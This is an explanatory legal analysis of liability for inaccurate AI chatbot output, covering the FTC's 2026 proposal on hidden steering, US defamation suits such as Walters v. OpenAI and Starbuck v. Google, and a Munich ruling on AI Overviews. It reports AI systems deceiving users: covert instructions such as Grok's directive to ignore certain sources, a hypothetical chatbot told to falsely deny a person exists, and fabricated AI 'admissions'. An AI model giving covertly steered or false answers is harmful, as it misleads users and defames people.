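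Berg could not claim compensation under the Product Liability Directive for lost clients or damage to her reputation. If the accusation caused a medically recognised illness such as depression, she could in principle claim for that, because the directive also protects people who never used the product. She would have to persuade a court that inventing a criminal conviction makes a chatbot unsafe, not just wrong.

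## The US proposal to treat hidden steering of answers as deception

On 1 July 2026, the FTC proposed applying the ban on deceptive practices to the aims that companies build into their AI systems. In the Workado case, the FTC had compared an advertised figure with the evidence for it. Under the proposal, a company that published no figure could still deceive customers by secretly training its chatbot to pursue a goal that users would not expect. The proposal treats accuracy as an aim, so a chatbot that often makes errors could comply if its developer was honestly trying to make it accurate.

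### From government purchasing to consumer law

The proposal follows two executive orders by President Trump. Order 14319, from July 2025, bars federal agencies from buying models that "sacrifice truthfulness and accuracy to ideological agendas", according to *FTC’s Proposed Policy Statement on AI Accuracy* (2026), an analysis by the law firm Arnold & Porter. The order requires models to be truth-seeking, which means answering factual questions truthfully and acknowledging uncertainty where reliable information is incomplete or contradictory. It also requires ideological neutrality, which means developers must not deliberately build in partisan judgements unless users ask for them or can readily see them. In December 2025, the White House budget office told agencies to put both principles into their contracts and to obtain documents such as model cards, which describe a model's properties,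 but it set no maximum error rate.

These rules apply to government purchases. Order 14365, also from December 2025, extended the idea to the private market by directing the FTC to explain how the ban on deception preempts (displaces) state laws that require "alterations of the truthful outputs of AI models". Both sitting commissioners voted to publish the FTC's draft *Policy Statement Concerning the Suppression of Accuracy in Artificial Intelligence Systems* (2026).

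### The Commission's argument

The FTC begins with what companies tell the public, quoting xAI's description of Grok as a "truth-seeking AI companion for unfiltered answers" and Anthropic's claim that it trained Claude to be "safe, accurate, and secure". It also finds an implied promise in the "inherent value proposition of AI systems as tools to solve human problems". The FTC argues that together these amount to a promise of "output that faithfully and accurately achieves users' stated objectives", within the limits of technology and resources.

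In a passage quoted in Reed Smith's *FTC proposes policy prohibiting deceptive steering of AI products and services*, the FTC argues that consumers reasonably expect "truthful and accurate outputs" and have "no basis to believe" that undisclosed ideological objectives distort the answers. In the FTC's view, a company that steers its system "toward unexpected objectives" breaks the promise of accuracy. The FTC gives the example of a developer that secretly trains a model to distort factual answers to correct what the developer sees as "historical injustices". Inside Privacy's *FTC Seeks Comment on Proposed Policy Statement Addressing AI Accuracy* (2026) lists two more examples, changing answers under political or public pressure and changing them to avoid liability under a state law.

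The departure must also be material. Under its 1983 policy on deception, the FTC generally presumes that express claims are material, and it can presume the same of information about a product's central characteristics. Whether a chatbot is designed to answer correctly is surely a central characteristic.

This argument is strong because users cannot see a chatbot's training or standing instructions, and a steered answer looks like any other. In February 2024, for example, Google's Gemini produced pictures of Black and Asian people as German soldiers of 1943. Google admitted that it had tuned the system to show a range of people without allowing for cases where that was wrong. A year later, users found that xAI had instructed Grok to ignore sources saying that Elon Musk, the company's owner, or Donald Trump spread misinformation. xAI blamed an employee and removed the instruction. Someone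 who had chosen Grok for "unfiltered answers" could fairly feel misled. To bring a case like that, the FTC would have to decide only whether the company hid an instruction that contradicted its advertising, not who spreads misinformation.

### Whether consumers expect what the FTC assumes

In a joint comment, Public Knowledge, Fight for the Future and the Electronic Frontier Foundation (2026) point out that the FTC cites no survey or complaint data about what consumers expect, though it requires companies to substantiate their own claims. They also argue that the slogans for Grok and Claude contain different promises, so consumers can see that developers have different priorities. Sayyed (2026), in comments posted on the website of the think tank TechFreedom, argues that the theory of implied promises goes beyond the FTC's own deception policy.

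The FTC could still win a particular case without a survey. US courts let it infer an implied claim from an advertisement when the claim is reasonably clear on its face. But that method requires an actual advertisement, so it gives much less support to a general finding about what every AI company has promised, especially when some of them sell tools for writing fiction.

Consumers may also expect some steering. A group of 21 state attorneys general, led by Massachusetts, argues that people assume the products they buy comply with the law, including laws against discrimination, and the civil liberties group ACLU (2026) makes the same point. An employer that buys a hiring tool would probably be more surprised to learn that the tool unlawfully rejected older applicants than that its developer had tried to prevent this.

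### Hallucinations and disclosure

The FTC excludes hallucinations that result from technical limits. It says they do not "in and of themselves raise issues under Section 5", the part of the FTC Act that bans deception, because they do not come from a decision to put another aim first. A company may still be deceiving consumers if it misstates how often its system hallucinates. Sayyed calls the exclusion a "sensible limiting principle".

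The attorneys general warn that developers may eventually be able to prevent hallucinations, and that any that remain would then reflect design choices. Guessing already partly reflects design choices, since models such as GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4 declined to answer at very different rates on SimpleQA Verified. If a developer trains its model to guess because users prefer a chatbot that always answers, some of the resulting errors come from putting popularity ahead of accuracy. Inside Privacy reads the draft as covering "ideological or other objectives", so the FTC's reasoning could apply to this developer. The FTC would have to find out why a system hallucinates before it could tell whether the exclusion applies.

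A company can avoid liability by disclosing its system's objectives. According to an FTC summary in Compliance Alliance's *Proposed Policy Statement Concerning the Suppression of Accuracy in Artificial Intelligence Systems* (2026), the company must make clear that it is "prioritizing objectives different than those consumers requested" or would otherwise expect. A sentence "buried in terms of service" or a single notice that later marketing contradicts may not be enough. More surprising objectives require more "persistent and prominent" disclosure.

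Disclosure is easy for a travel chatbot, which can display "We list partner hotels first" beside its results. A general-purpose chatbot has many aims, and the FTC accepts that such systems must balance accuracy with clarity, relevance and brevity. Few users would read a list of every compromise. Arnold & Porter also consider it unclear whether a company could simply state that it designs its outputs to comply with the law, including anti-discrimination law. The FTC could make the rule more workable by requiring companies to disclose an aim only if it would lead a system to give a factual answer that its developer has reason to think is false or misleading.

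### No definition and no neutral starting point

The FTC does not clearly define "accuracy", "objectivity", "ideological objectives" or "best output", and Arnold & Porter expect companies to object to this. The trade association ACT notes that the best response from a creative-writing tool differs from the best response from an assistant for children. Public Knowledge, Fight for the Future and the Electronic Frontier Foundation go further and argue that accuracy is an incoherent concept for a language model as a whole, just as nobody can say whether a search engine's algorithm is accurate. Their argument overstates the problem, because one can measure a model's error rate on closed questions, such as when a law took effect. It is right about contested questions, such as whether the law was a good one, and most ideological disputes are about such questions.

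The attorneys general share ZwillGen's objection that a model has no natural course for "steering" to alter, because developers shape its output at every stage through their choice of training data, fine-tuning and feedback from human raters. Before fine-tuning and human feedback, a model may not even stop when it has answered. The raters who then teach it which answers are better also bring their own views. If a developer were ordered to remove all steering, it would not have a finished product left.

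The Commission can largely answer this objection because deception depends on a gap between the stated aim and the real one, not on a neutral starting point. No newspaper has a neutral starting point either, but one that sells "independent reviews" and secretly takes money from restaurants deceives its readers. The objection is stronger against the FTC's language about suppressed accuracy and distorted outputs, because an examiner can show that an answer is distorted only by comparing it with something else.

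### Whether reducing bias makes a system less accurate

The FTC assumes that a company trying to avoid discriminatory results may have to give up some accuracy. In a passage quoted in IAPP's *A view from DC*, the agency calls it "predictable" that a company would put "so-called 'equity'" first and hide the resulting "loss of accuracy". The National Consumer Law Center replies in *Proposed Policy Would Create Confusion and Reduce Compliance with Antidiscrimination Laws* that this assumption contradicts more than a decade of research on AI systems. The ACLU gives the example of a LinkedIn algorithm that recommended men over women because men searched for jobs more aggressively, not because they were better qualified. Correcting for that difference would bring the recommendations closer to what employers want to know.

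Either side can be right, depending on the correction. Suppose a hiring tool reads 900 domestic diplomas and 100 foreign ones, and misreads 2% of the domestic diplomas and 12% of the foreign ones. It makes 18 + 12 = 30 errors, or 3% overall. If the developer trains it on more foreign diplomas and reduces their error rate to 4%, the tool becomes both fairer and more accurate, with 18 + 4 = 22 errors, or 2.2% overall.

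Now suppose that 60% of the domestic applicants and 40% of the foreign ones hold the required degree, and the developer instead makes the tool report the degree equally often in both groups. To reach 60% among the 100 foreign applicants, the tool has to credit about 20 people with a degree they don't have. This makes it less accurate, and an employer who was not told would have good reason to complain.

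The FTC's concern therefore applies to the second correction but not the first. The attorneys general overstate their case when they write that adjustments made to comply with the law never reduce accuracy. But the FTC has not shown that state laws push companies towards the second kind of correction. It could settle the question in a particular case by measuring the error rate before and after the change.

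### The claim that federal law displaces state law

The FTC's main example is Colorado. The state's 2024 AI Act required companies to guard against discriminatory outcomes, including some that arose from how their customers used a system. Colorado replaced it in May 2026 with a narrower law, but the FTC objects that developers could still be liable for discrimination by their customers. Developers might alter their systems' output to protect themselves. If they did so without adequate disclosure, compliance with Colorado law would be no defence.

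The FTC then argues that federal law implicitly displaces a state law of this kind wherever the two conflict, though it concedes that the FTC Act does not expressly displace state law. The two conflict if companies cannot comply with both, or if the state law obstructs what Congress was trying to achieve.

The disclosure route makes the first kind of conflict hard to find. If a company can adjust its system to satisfy Colorado's law and tell users it has done so, it can comply with both laws. Sayyed, who supports parts of the draft, agrees that this concession undermines the preemption argument. The FTC could instead rely on the second kind and argue, as Arnold & Porter suggest, that state laws encourage changes that are hard for companies to disclose fully. That claim is weaker, because Congress banned deception and a state law that leaves companies free to tell the truth does little to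 obstruct the ban. Public Knowledge, Fight for the Future and the Electronic Frontier Foundation add that the FTC has not identified any state law that requires deception.

The FTC also cannot displace a law through a policy statement, which describes how an agency intends to use its powers and binds neither courts nor companies. In *Comments of the Electronic Privacy Information Center* (2026), the privacy group EPIC accuses the agency of trying to do what Congress has declined to do, since attempts to pass a moratorium on state AI laws failed. EPIC also argues that a company that breaks a state AI law is more likely to be deceiving consumers than one that complies. The statement could still affect companies before any court rules on it, because a cautious developer may not want to be the test case.

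### Free speech

In *Moody v. NetChoice* (2024), the US Supreme Court treated a social media platform's choices about which posts to show as expression that the First Amendment protects. The ACLU argues that developers make similar choices when they decide what a model should say. It cites OpenAI's Model Spec, a public document on how the company wants its models to behave, which includes an instruction not to "contribute to extremist agendas that promote violence". If these are editorial choices, the government cannot lawfully correct them to balance public debate.

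The FTC would probably reply that the Constitution does not protect misleading commercial statements. But TechFreedom (2026) points out that the agency has traditionally regulated commercial speech, which does "no more than propose a commercial transaction". That description covers an advertisement for a chatbot but not the chatbot's answer about the causes of a war. The FTC therefore has a strong legal case for challenging a slogan such as "unfiltered answers", but a much weaker one for ordering a company to retrain its model.

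Disclosure falls between these two. US courts allow the government to require sellers to disclose "purely factual and uncontroversial information." That could include the text of a chatbot's standing instructions, but it would not include a notice that a company "puts equity ahead of accuracy," because the company may sincerely believe that its adjustments make answers more accurate.

The draft's political background makes the constitutional problem worse. Order 14319 lists "critical race theory", "unconscious bias" and "systemic racism" among the ideas it opposes, and the FTC's examples reflect the same political views. Public Knowledge, Fight for the Future and the Electronic Frontier Foundation warn that a later Commission could use the same theory against a model's answers about climate science or vaccines. The Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, compares the draft with the FTC's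 February 2026 warning to Apple News about how it selects stories. The agency could reduce this concern by treating Grok's instruction about Musk and Trump as it would treat an instruction favouring their opponents.

The ACLU does not extend this protection to everything an AI system does. It treats rejecting a job applicant or refusing a loan as conduct, where states can prohibit discrimination. On this view, Colorado can regulate the hiring tool's decisions, but the FTC cannot regulate a chatbot's account of history.

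### What could prove hidden steering

A wrong answer is weak evidence of a hidden aim, because ordinary hallucinations look the same. An investigator would need evidence of what the company intended and how its choices affected the answers.

| Evidence | What it can show | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Training instructions and internal messages | What the company wanted | Whether the training worked |
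| A published model specification | What the company told the public | Whether its private instructions differ |
| The system prompt (standing instructions) | What the product is told to do | Aims built in through training |
| Paired prompts | Whether similar requests get different treatment | Why they do |
| The same questions with and without a suspected instruction | What the instruction changes | Whether users would expect it |

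The FTC can demand internal documents during an investigation. Steptoe's *FTC Proposes Policy Statement Addressing AI Accuracy Under State AI Laws* (2026), another law firm's analysis, advises companies to consider whether they properly document their decisions about steering and competing objectives. These records would be the most direct evidence of intent, for or against the company.

Outsiders can test a chatbot with paired prompts, which differ in only one respect. An examiner might ask it 500 times each for an essay in favour of tax cuts and one in favour of tax rises, varying the other details in the same way for both. If it refuses 12% of the first set and 6% of the second, the gap is 6 percentage points, with a margin of error of about 3.5 points, so it is unlikely to be due to chance. But the gap could come from patterns in the training text that nobody at the company chose or noticed.

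The last test in the table is more informative because it provides a baseline, which a trained model otherwise lacks. Suppose a chatbot gets 3% of 1,000 factual questions wrong without an instruction and 8% wrong with it. The instruction has made the chatbot less accurate, regardless of what a neutral model would have said. If the company knew this, kept the instruction secret and advertised the chatbot as truthful, the FTC would have a strong case. The test is harder to run on aims built in through training, because the company would need an earlier version of the model or would have to train another for comparison.

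The groups behind the joint comment suggest requiring companies to publish the system prompts of commercial models. They cite a 2026 study in which 89% of participants supported some transparency about these prompts. Order 14319 lets federal suppliers disclose ideological judgements this way. Publication would have exposed Grok's instruction at once, but it would have revealed little about a bias that came from the raters' preferences.

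### Status of the proposal

The Federal Register, the US government's official journal, still listed the statement as a proposal at the end of August 2026, and the FTC does not appear to have adopted a final version since. Adoption would not create a new legal duty. BCLP's *Ctrl Alt Deceive* describes policy statements as normally the least binding form of agency guidance. The FTC could bring a case on this theory without adopting the statement, since it would rely on the existing ban on deception. A court would then decide whether the theory is sound.

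### Anna Berg under the FTC proposal

The proposal barely affects Anna Berg's case, because the invented conviction is a hallucination, not something the company wanted its chatbot to say. The repetition on day 20 may show that the company handles complaints badly, but slow correction is not hidden steering. Her position would change only if an investigator found evidence of such steering, such as an instruction from the company to disparage accountants who criticised it.

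If the company blocks her name after the complaint, its attempt to help her could raise more questions under the proposal than the accusation did. A chatbot that replies that it cannot answer questions about Anna Berg lets users know that it is withholding an answer. But if the company makes it reply that no accountant by that name exists, the company is deliberately giving users a false answer for a reason they cannot see.

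## Defamation in the United States: false statements and the care expected

The US laws covered so far do little for someone whom a chatbot falsely calls a criminal. Consumer law mainly protects buyers and users, and the FTC's proposal excuses hallucinations. Defamation law covers false statements that damage a person's reputation, but the person must also prove that the company was at fault. Any duty of accuracy comes from that requirement. Courts consider how much care the company took or what its staff knew, rather than how often its model is wrong.

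### The elements and the two fault standards

Each state has its own defamation law, but the main elements are similar. According to *Defamation in the AI Era*, a guide by the law firm Quinn Emanuel, the plaintiff must show that the defendant published a false statement of fact about her to a third party, was at fault in doing so, and harmed her reputation. One reader is enough for publication, so an answer to a single user may count if the law treats the developer as the speaker. The parties seldom dispute falsity, because the model's accusations are usually invented.

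The degree of fault a plaintiff must prove depends on who the plaintiff is. A private person generally has to prove negligence, which means that the defendant took less care than a reasonable publisher would have. A public figure, such as a politician or a celebrity, has to prove actual malice, which means that the defendant knew the statement was false or recklessly disregarded whether it was. The term does not refer to spite. The plaintiff must prove actual malice by clear and convincing evidence, a higher standard than the usual "more likely than not".

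The US Supreme Court introduced the actual malice rule in *New York Times v. Sullivan* (1964) to protect public debate. In mid-2026 it declined to hear a case against CNN that, as Techdirt reported, the lawyer Alan Dershowitz had hoped would overturn the rule.

Neither standard includes an error rate. A developer that took reasonable care can win even if its chatbot is wrong 30% of the time, but one whose staff knew that a particular accusation was false and let the chatbot repeat it can lose even if the chatbot is right 99.99% of the time.

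Both standards assume that somebody reads a statement before publishing it, but nobody at a chatbot company reads an answer before the user does. Quinn Emanuel considers it implausible that a language model itself "knew" whether its next word was true. Courts therefore have to look for fault in how people designed and tested the system, or in how they handled complaints.

### Walters v. OpenAI: a reader who did not believe the answer

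Loeb & Loeb's *Walters v. OpenAI, L.L.C* describes how the journalist Frederick Riehl asked ChatGPT in 2023 to summarise a lawsuit that the Second Amendment Foundation, a gun rights group, had brought against Washington state's attorney general. ChatGPT correctly summarised the parts of the complaint that Riehl pasted in, but when he supplied only a link, it replied that it could not access the internet. When he kept trying, it answered that the suit accused Mark Walters, a radio host, of embezzling money from the foundation. The suit had nothing to do with embezzlement, and Riehl, who had a copy of the complaint, found within 90 minutes that the answer was false.

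Walters sued OpenAI in Georgia. OpenAI asked the court to dismiss the case, arguing that Riehl knew the answer was false and that the company's terms of use warned of errors. The court refused in January 2024, according to the law firm Ballard Spahr (2024). OpenAI won in May 2025, after both sides had gathered evidence but without a trial.

The court first held that the answer was not defamatory, because a reasonable reader in Riehl's position would not have taken it as fact. ChatGPT had responded that it couldn't open the link and that its training data ended before the lawsuit began. Riehl had also seen several warnings about errors and knew from experience that ChatGPT produced fabricated answers. According to the ABA Journal, an expert for OpenAI testified that the output also contained contradictions and "other red flags".

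Walters had argued that a warning should not stop an answer from counting as a statement of fact. In a brief quoted in Law360's *Talk Show Host Says OpenAI Can't Duck Ga. Defamation Suit* (2025), he compared OpenAI to a "neighborhood gossip" who admits that a rumour may be untrue and then repeats it. This is a good objection to relying on general warnings, because if small print had that effect, no chatbot could defame anyone. The law professor Eric Goldman likewise notes in *ChatGPT Defeats Defamation Lawsuit Over Hallucination* that such a rule would make these lawsuits pointless. But Riehl, unlike a user who has seen only a general warning, had specific reasons to distrust the answer he received, and he did distrust it.

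### Why OpenAI was not negligent

The court also found no negligence. Walters had to show what precautions a reasonable publisher in OpenAI's position would have taken and that OpenAI had not taken them, but he offered evidence of neither. OpenAI's expert testified that the company led the industry in trying to reduce such errors, and Walters did not rebut this. The court also counted OpenAI's warnings in the company's favour.

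Walters's lawyer argued instead that a prudent person would not release a system that makes up false statements about people. The court replied that a publisher is not negligent merely because it knows it can make a mistake. Otherwise, OpenAI would be liable for every false and damaging answer no matter how careful it had been. That would be strict liability, and Georgia law requires at least negligence.

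The court was right that merely knowing that errors will happen is not negligence, since every newspaper knows it will print some. But newspaper editors check stories, and nobody checked ChatGPT's answer. Walters could have argued that a reasonable developer would have added a particular safeguard, such as withholding accusations of crime that have no source, and he could have called an expert to explain what it would cost. He gave the court no evidence to consider on that argument, so the court did not reject it.

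He could also have asked what accuracy testing OpenAI had done. Canadian privacy regulators later found that the company had never tested the accuracy of GPT-3.5's and GPT-4's statements about people. The lack of testing would have weakened OpenAI's claim that it took more care than its competitors, unless they had not tested this either.

The court also classed Walters as a public figure, so he had to prove actual malice, but he could not show even negligence. He admitted that the answer had not harmed him. He had also never asked OpenAI for a correction, which Georgia law requires before a plaintiff can recover punitive damages (extra money to punish the defendant). Goldman thinks the case was too weak to offer much guidance, and because the decision came from a trial court, it does not bind other courts.

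### Starbuck v. Google: complaints before the answers

Robby Starbuck, a conservative activist, alleged that before suing Meta he had repeatedly told the company that its AI was falsely linking him to Holocaust denial and the riot at the US Capitol on 6 January 2021, and that Meta failed to correct the statements. The case settled in August 2025 without a ruling. According to reports that Quinn Emanuel cites, Meta agreed to hire him as a consultant on political bias in its AI.

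Starbuck sued Google two months later in Delaware. He listed 22 false outputs that its AI tools produced between 14 August and 17 October 2025, including accusations of rape and stalking, a conviction for assault, and a story that he had shot a man in the leg. Google does not contend that any of them is true. Starbuck alleges that he complained publicly on X in December 2023 and February 2024, and that Google's legal department received letters he sent on 31 July and 12 August 2025, both before the first of the 22 outputs.

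Courts usually judge fault at the moment of publication, so a newspaper's later refusal to correct an article is only indirect evidence of what the editor knew when it went to print. A chatbot generates a new answer each time. If it repeats a claim after a complaint, that answer is arguably a new publication by a company that has already been told the claim is false.

In *Starbuck v. Google LLC* (2026), Judge Adams refused on 24 July to dismiss the suit. Google had relied on *Walters*, and the judge distinguished that case on two main points:

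- **Warnings.** The Georgia court had evidence of which warnings Riehl saw. Starbuck's complaint did not mention any, and Adams could not tell what Google's warnings said, how prominent they were, or who had seen them.
- **Knowledge.** Walters had no evidence that anyone at OpenAI could have known the answer would probably be false. Starbuck alleged that he had told Google about the problem in advance, and that Google had deliberately designed its AI to defame him.

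The ruling only allows the case to continue. At this stage, Delaware courts assume that the plaintiff's factual allegations are true and ask only whether success is possible. For example, neither side had given Adams the two letters, but she accepted that they might have identified the same 22 claims and reached the people responsible for the AI's output.

Adams was equally lenient about the size of the audience. Starbuck alleges that 2,843,917 users received false statements about him, a figure that came from Google's AI. Google objected that he was asking the court to rely on a system that, by his own account, repeatedly made false statements. Adams answered that the AI's count might be correct. It probably isn't, because a language model has no record of other people's conversations unless its developer connects it to one, and it can easily generate a precise number without any data behind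 it.

The same doubt applies to the AI's "admission" that Google had engineered a bias against people its executives disagreed with. Calvert (2026), in *Defamation by AI Hallucination*, highlights this way of proving actual malice, which the judge called "sensational". If Google's internal records do not support the admission, the case will depend much more on the complaints.

To win, Starbuck must prove that the particular people responsible for the outputs acted with actual malice. A letter that a lawyer filed and forgot may not be enough. The variety of the accusations is another obstacle, since Google would not learn from a complaint about an invented assault that its AI was going to invent a shooting. Together, *Walters* and *Starbuck* suggest that the outcome may depend on how specific the company's knowledge was.

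| What the responsible people know | Likely effect on a claim of actual malice |
|---|---|
| The model sometimes makes false statements | Not enough, according to *Walters* |
| The model keeps inventing crimes about one person | Unsettled, and may depend on what they did about it |
| The model is making a specific accusation that is false | Strong evidence if they could have stopped it and did not |

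The middle row is the hardest to judge. People who know that their system repeatedly invents crimes about one man have good reason to doubt its next accusation against him. Leaving the system unchanged looks much more like recklessness than OpenAI's conduct did in *Walters*, but trying several fixes that only partly worked does not.

### False summaries in search results

Other plaintiffs are suing over AI Overviews, the AI-written summaries in Google's search results. James Keene pleaded guilty to a drug conspiracy in 1997, then helped the FBI gather evidence against a suspected serial killer in exchange for a pardon. According to Reason's *Federal Court Allows Libel-by-AI Claim to Go Forward* (2026), he alleges that in May and June 2025 searches for his name produced AI Overviews stating that he was serving a life sentence, in one version for murdering three women. The overviews cited a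 Wikipedia page that contained no such claim. Keene complained to Google three times and says it apologised each time.

Google argued that its disclaimers would stop ordinary users from taking AI Overviews as fact, as Mealey's *Google* (2026) reported in January. Thomas Durkin, a federal judge in Illinois, postponed that question because the two sides disagree about whether a disclaimer appeared. On 14 September 2026, he let the claim proceed on three of the four overviews. The exception was a statement that Keene had been convicted of drug trafficking.

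Durkin also rejected the argument that readers could have followed the link and found the mistake. A citation suggests that someone has already checked the facts, so readers have less reason to look further. He distinguished *Walters* because a person who types a name into Google wants facts, whereas Riehl had chosen to ask an AI to write something for him. This distinction fits the two cases well but may work poorly in future ones, because chatbots now also search the web and cite sources, and many people use them as search engines.

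Keene filed an amended complaint on 14 October. Bot Mutiny's *Keene Amends Defamation Suit Against Google* (2026) reports his allegation that the false statements continued until at least late September 2026. One, from June 2026, placed him in a prison in Butner, North Carolina, as an overview had a year earlier. If Keene can prove that this claim was repeated and that Google apologised for the earlier version, he will have strong evidence that people at Google knew this specific claim was false.

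Wolf River Electric, a solar company in Minnesota, has the advantage of measurable losses. PPC Land's *Minnesota solar company sues Google over false AI generated claims* reports that the company's sales staff noticed cancelled contracts in late 2024. Former customers said Google searches had led them to believe that the state's attorney general had sued the company for deceptive sales practices, but there was no such lawsuit. One cancelled contract was worth $150,000, and the company estimates its total damages at $110 million to $210 million.

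*Google Missed Key Deadline in Suit Alleging Google's AI Libeled Business* (The Volokh Conspiracy, 2026) points out that Wolf River also appears not to be a public figure, which makes its case considerably stronger than earlier ones. If so, it would need to prove only negligence, at least to recover its actual losses. The case may become the first real test of what reasonable care means for an AI system.

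Two newer suits concern distorted summaries. A federal court found that Sergii Grybniak had sold crypto assets without registering them, but it did not find that he had committed fraud, and he settled without admitting any. According to Reason's *Two New Large Libel Models Lawsuits* (2026), he alleges that answers from Google's Gemini and xAI's Grok said a court had held him responsible for deception or fraud, and that they continued to say so after he complained. In the terms used for measuring accuracy, such answers are unfaithful to their source documents.

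| Case | Alleged error | Latest known stage |
|---|---|---|
| *Battle v. Microsoft* | Merged an educator with a convicted terrorist of almost the same name | Sent to arbitration in October 2024 |
| *Walters v. OpenAI* | Invented an accusation of embezzlement | OpenAI won in May 2025 |
| *Starbuck v. Meta* | Linked him to the Capitol riot | Settled in August 2025 |
| *Wolf River v. Google* | Invented a government lawsuit | Returned to Minnesota state court in January 2026 |
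| *Starbuck v. Google* | Invented crimes and accusations | Allowed to proceed in July 2026 |
| *Keene v. Google* | Invented a life sentence | Allowed to proceed in part in September 2026 |
| *Grybniak v. Google* and *v. X.AI* | Overstated a court's findings | Newly filed in mid-2026 |

### Whether Section 230 protects a model's own words

Section 230 of the Communications Decency Act (1996) generally prevents courts from treating an online service as the publisher of content that someone else provided. If a forum user defames a neighbour, the neighbour can usually sue the user but not the forum. The protection does not cover content that the service created or developed, even in part.

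A chatbot's developer could argue that the model only rearranges other people's writing. This argument is plausible when the system quotes a web page word for word, but much weaker when it composes a new accusation, because no other person provided that accusation. Keene and Wolf River both allege that the pages Google cited did not contain the false claims. A distorted summary falls between these two cases, but in Grybniak's case the damaging part is the alleged exaggeration, which came from the model.

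Quinn Emanuel describes the question as unsettled. In *Bouck*, a court let claims against a social media platform proceed on the theory that its generative AI tools could make it a creator of unlawful content (Katten, *Kattison Avenue Newsletter*, 2026). The ruling was preliminary and does not bind other courts.

Neither *Walters* nor *Starbuck v. Google* settles whether Section 230 immunity applies. The Georgia court in *Walters* decided for OpenAI on other grounds, and Google did not include Section 230 among its three arguments for dismissing Starbuck's suit. A company with a strong claim to immunity would normally raise it early, so Google's lawyers may have doubted that the defense would work, though they could have left it out for tactical reasons.

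### Whether reasonable care can be measured

Goldman warns that judging a company by industry practice raises expensive questions of fact. The questions are which companies make up the industry, what their standards are, and whether the defendant should have adopted a newer, better method. He adds that OpenAI, as the largest company in the field, practically sets the standard it has to meet.

Error rates might seem to offer a more objective comparison, but the published benchmarks leave out claims about private people. If invented crimes are rare, comparing two companies takes an enormous test. For small error rates *p*₁ and *p*₂, the number of answers to grade from each chatbot is roughly

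*n* = 7.85 × (*p*₁ + *p*₂)/(*p*₁ − *p*₂)²

Suppose one chatbot invents a crime in 2 of every 10,000 answers and its rival in 1 of every 10,000. A test would need about 235,000 answers from each chatbot to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference at the usual 5% significance level. Few plaintiffs could pay for that, although they can ask a court to order the company to hand over its own test results.

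It also matters which competing model the plaintiff chooses for comparison. A plaintiff could point out that GPT-5 gave far more wrong answers on SimpleQA Verified than Claude Opus 4, which declined to answer more often, and argue that OpenAI should have trained GPT-5 to do the same. OpenAI could reply that GPT-5 also gave far more right answers, and that users would lose some of them if it declined more often.

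Negligence law can weigh such trade-offs with a formula from *United States v. Carroll Towing* (1947), a shipping case. Failing to take a precaution is negligent if its burden is smaller than the probability of harm multiplied by the size of the loss. Suppose a chatbot answers ten million questions a year about private people and invents a crime in one answer in 10,000. If each of the resulting 1,000 false accusations does $2,000 of harm on average, the total is $2 million. A filter that stops 90% of them would prevent $1.8 million of harm, so if it cost $500,000 a year, a company that refused to use it would look careless. If the chatbot invented a crime only once in a million answers, the same filter would prevent just $18,000 of harm, and going without it would be reasonable.

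In a real case, the average harm and the value of the true answers that the filter blocks would be rough guesses. The Georgia court also measured care against the practice of the profession, not a formula. The calculation still shows where an error rate would fit into a negligence claim, as evidence of how much a particular precaution was worth. A general claim to have "industry-leading" safeguards does not provide that evidence.

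Precautions are easier to examine. A court can find out whether a chatbot searches for a source before it describes someone's criminal record, whether the developer tested its answers about private people, and whether rivals took more precautions. The evidence is simpler still after someone has complained, because the company's records should show when the complaint arrived, who read it and what they changed.

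### Anna Berg under US defamation law

Berg is almost certainly a private figure, so she would generally have to prove negligence. The first answer meets most of the other requirements. It is a false statement of fact about her, and a user read it. That user had seen only a general warning and had none of Riehl's particular reasons to disbelieve the answer. If the user was a client who then left, Berg can also show a loss.

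Berg's claim over the first answer is weakest on fault. The company had not heard of her before day 10, and under the reasoning in *Walters*, a company is not negligent merely because it knows its chatbot sometimes errs. The chatbot's low overall error rate and the company's warning would also help the defense. Berg would need more specific proof, such as company tests showing that the chatbot invented convictions for private people, or evidence that competitors withheld unsourced accusations of crime.

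Her case over the answer on day 20 is much stronger, because by then the company had known about the exact claim for ten days. If she had sent proof that she had no convictions and nobody acted on it, a jury could easily find that a reasonable company would have blocked the claim. The company would have a better defence if it had promptly installed a filter that then missed an unusual wording.

If Berg herself asked the question on day 20 to check whether the company had fixed the problem, no third party read the answer, so it was not a publication. The answer would still be evidence that the company had failed to stop the claim, but to sue for defamation she would need to show that someone else had read the claim.

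Even if Berg counts as a private plaintiff, she may have to prove actual malice to recover more than her provable losses. Quinn Emanuel notes that private plaintiffs may need to prove it to get presumed damages, which require no proof of a specific loss, if the statement concerns a matter of public interest. A court might decide that an accountant's alleged fraud is such a matter. Berg would then have to show that the people responsible for the chatbot's output knew the accusation was false, or seriously doubted it, and let the chatbot repeat it. An email in which one of them accepted her proof on day 11 would be much stronger evidence of this than any error rate.

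## Defamation outside the United States: whose statement it is

US courts have examined how much care a company took (*Walters*) and what its staff knew (*Starbuck*). A German court can order someone to stop repeating a falsehood without finding fault, so it mainly has to decide whose statement it is. If a chatbot's sentence is the company's own, the company must stop making it, however careful it was. A company that only helps people find what others have written usually has to act only after a clear complaint.

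### The Munich case

The leading decision is a judgment of 28 May 2026 by the Munich Regional Court I (LG München I, 2026). The claimants were a publishing house and its subsidiary. When users typed the publisher's name into Google, autocomplete suggested adding the word "Betrugsmasche" (scam). In January 2026, the suggested search produced AI Overviews that began with "Yes" and described dubious business practices, subscription traps and frequent changes of name. The overviews had mixed up the claimants with other firms.

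The publishers' lawyers complained by email on 2 February. Google replied that it could not process complaints sent to that address and referred them to an online form, which they then used. A similar overview appeared on 10 February, and two weeks later Google asked for more information.

The court prohibited Google from repeating most of the claims, with a fine of up to €250,000 for each violation. It based the order on the right of companies to protect their reputation, which German courts derive from the civil code and the constitution. The GDPR did not apply because it protects only natural persons. The companies could not rely on the AI Act either, because its only remedy was a complaint to the supervisory authority. But the court used one of the Act's definitions when it called Google the "provider" of the AI that wrote the overviews.

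### Why the words were Google's own

Google argued that it had only displayed other people's information. LG München I rejected this because the overviews presented the material in their own words and order. They answered the user's question, listed features of the alleged scam and recommended what to do about it. The court also reasoned that Google had introduced the AI and offered it to users, and that only Google could influence its algorithms.

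The court gave more weight to the fact that some of the claims appeared in none of the linked pages. No source connected the publishers with the other firms. The first source the overviews cited was a law firm's warning about a different company, and it did not mention the publishers.

The third reason was that the publishers could not sue whoever wrote the linked pages, because those pages did not contain the claims. If Google had to act only on obvious violations, nobody would be answerable for a false claim that took some investigation to disprove. This argument is strongest for invented claims, because when an overview accurately repeats a false article, the injured person can at least sue the article's writer.

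### The search-engine precedents

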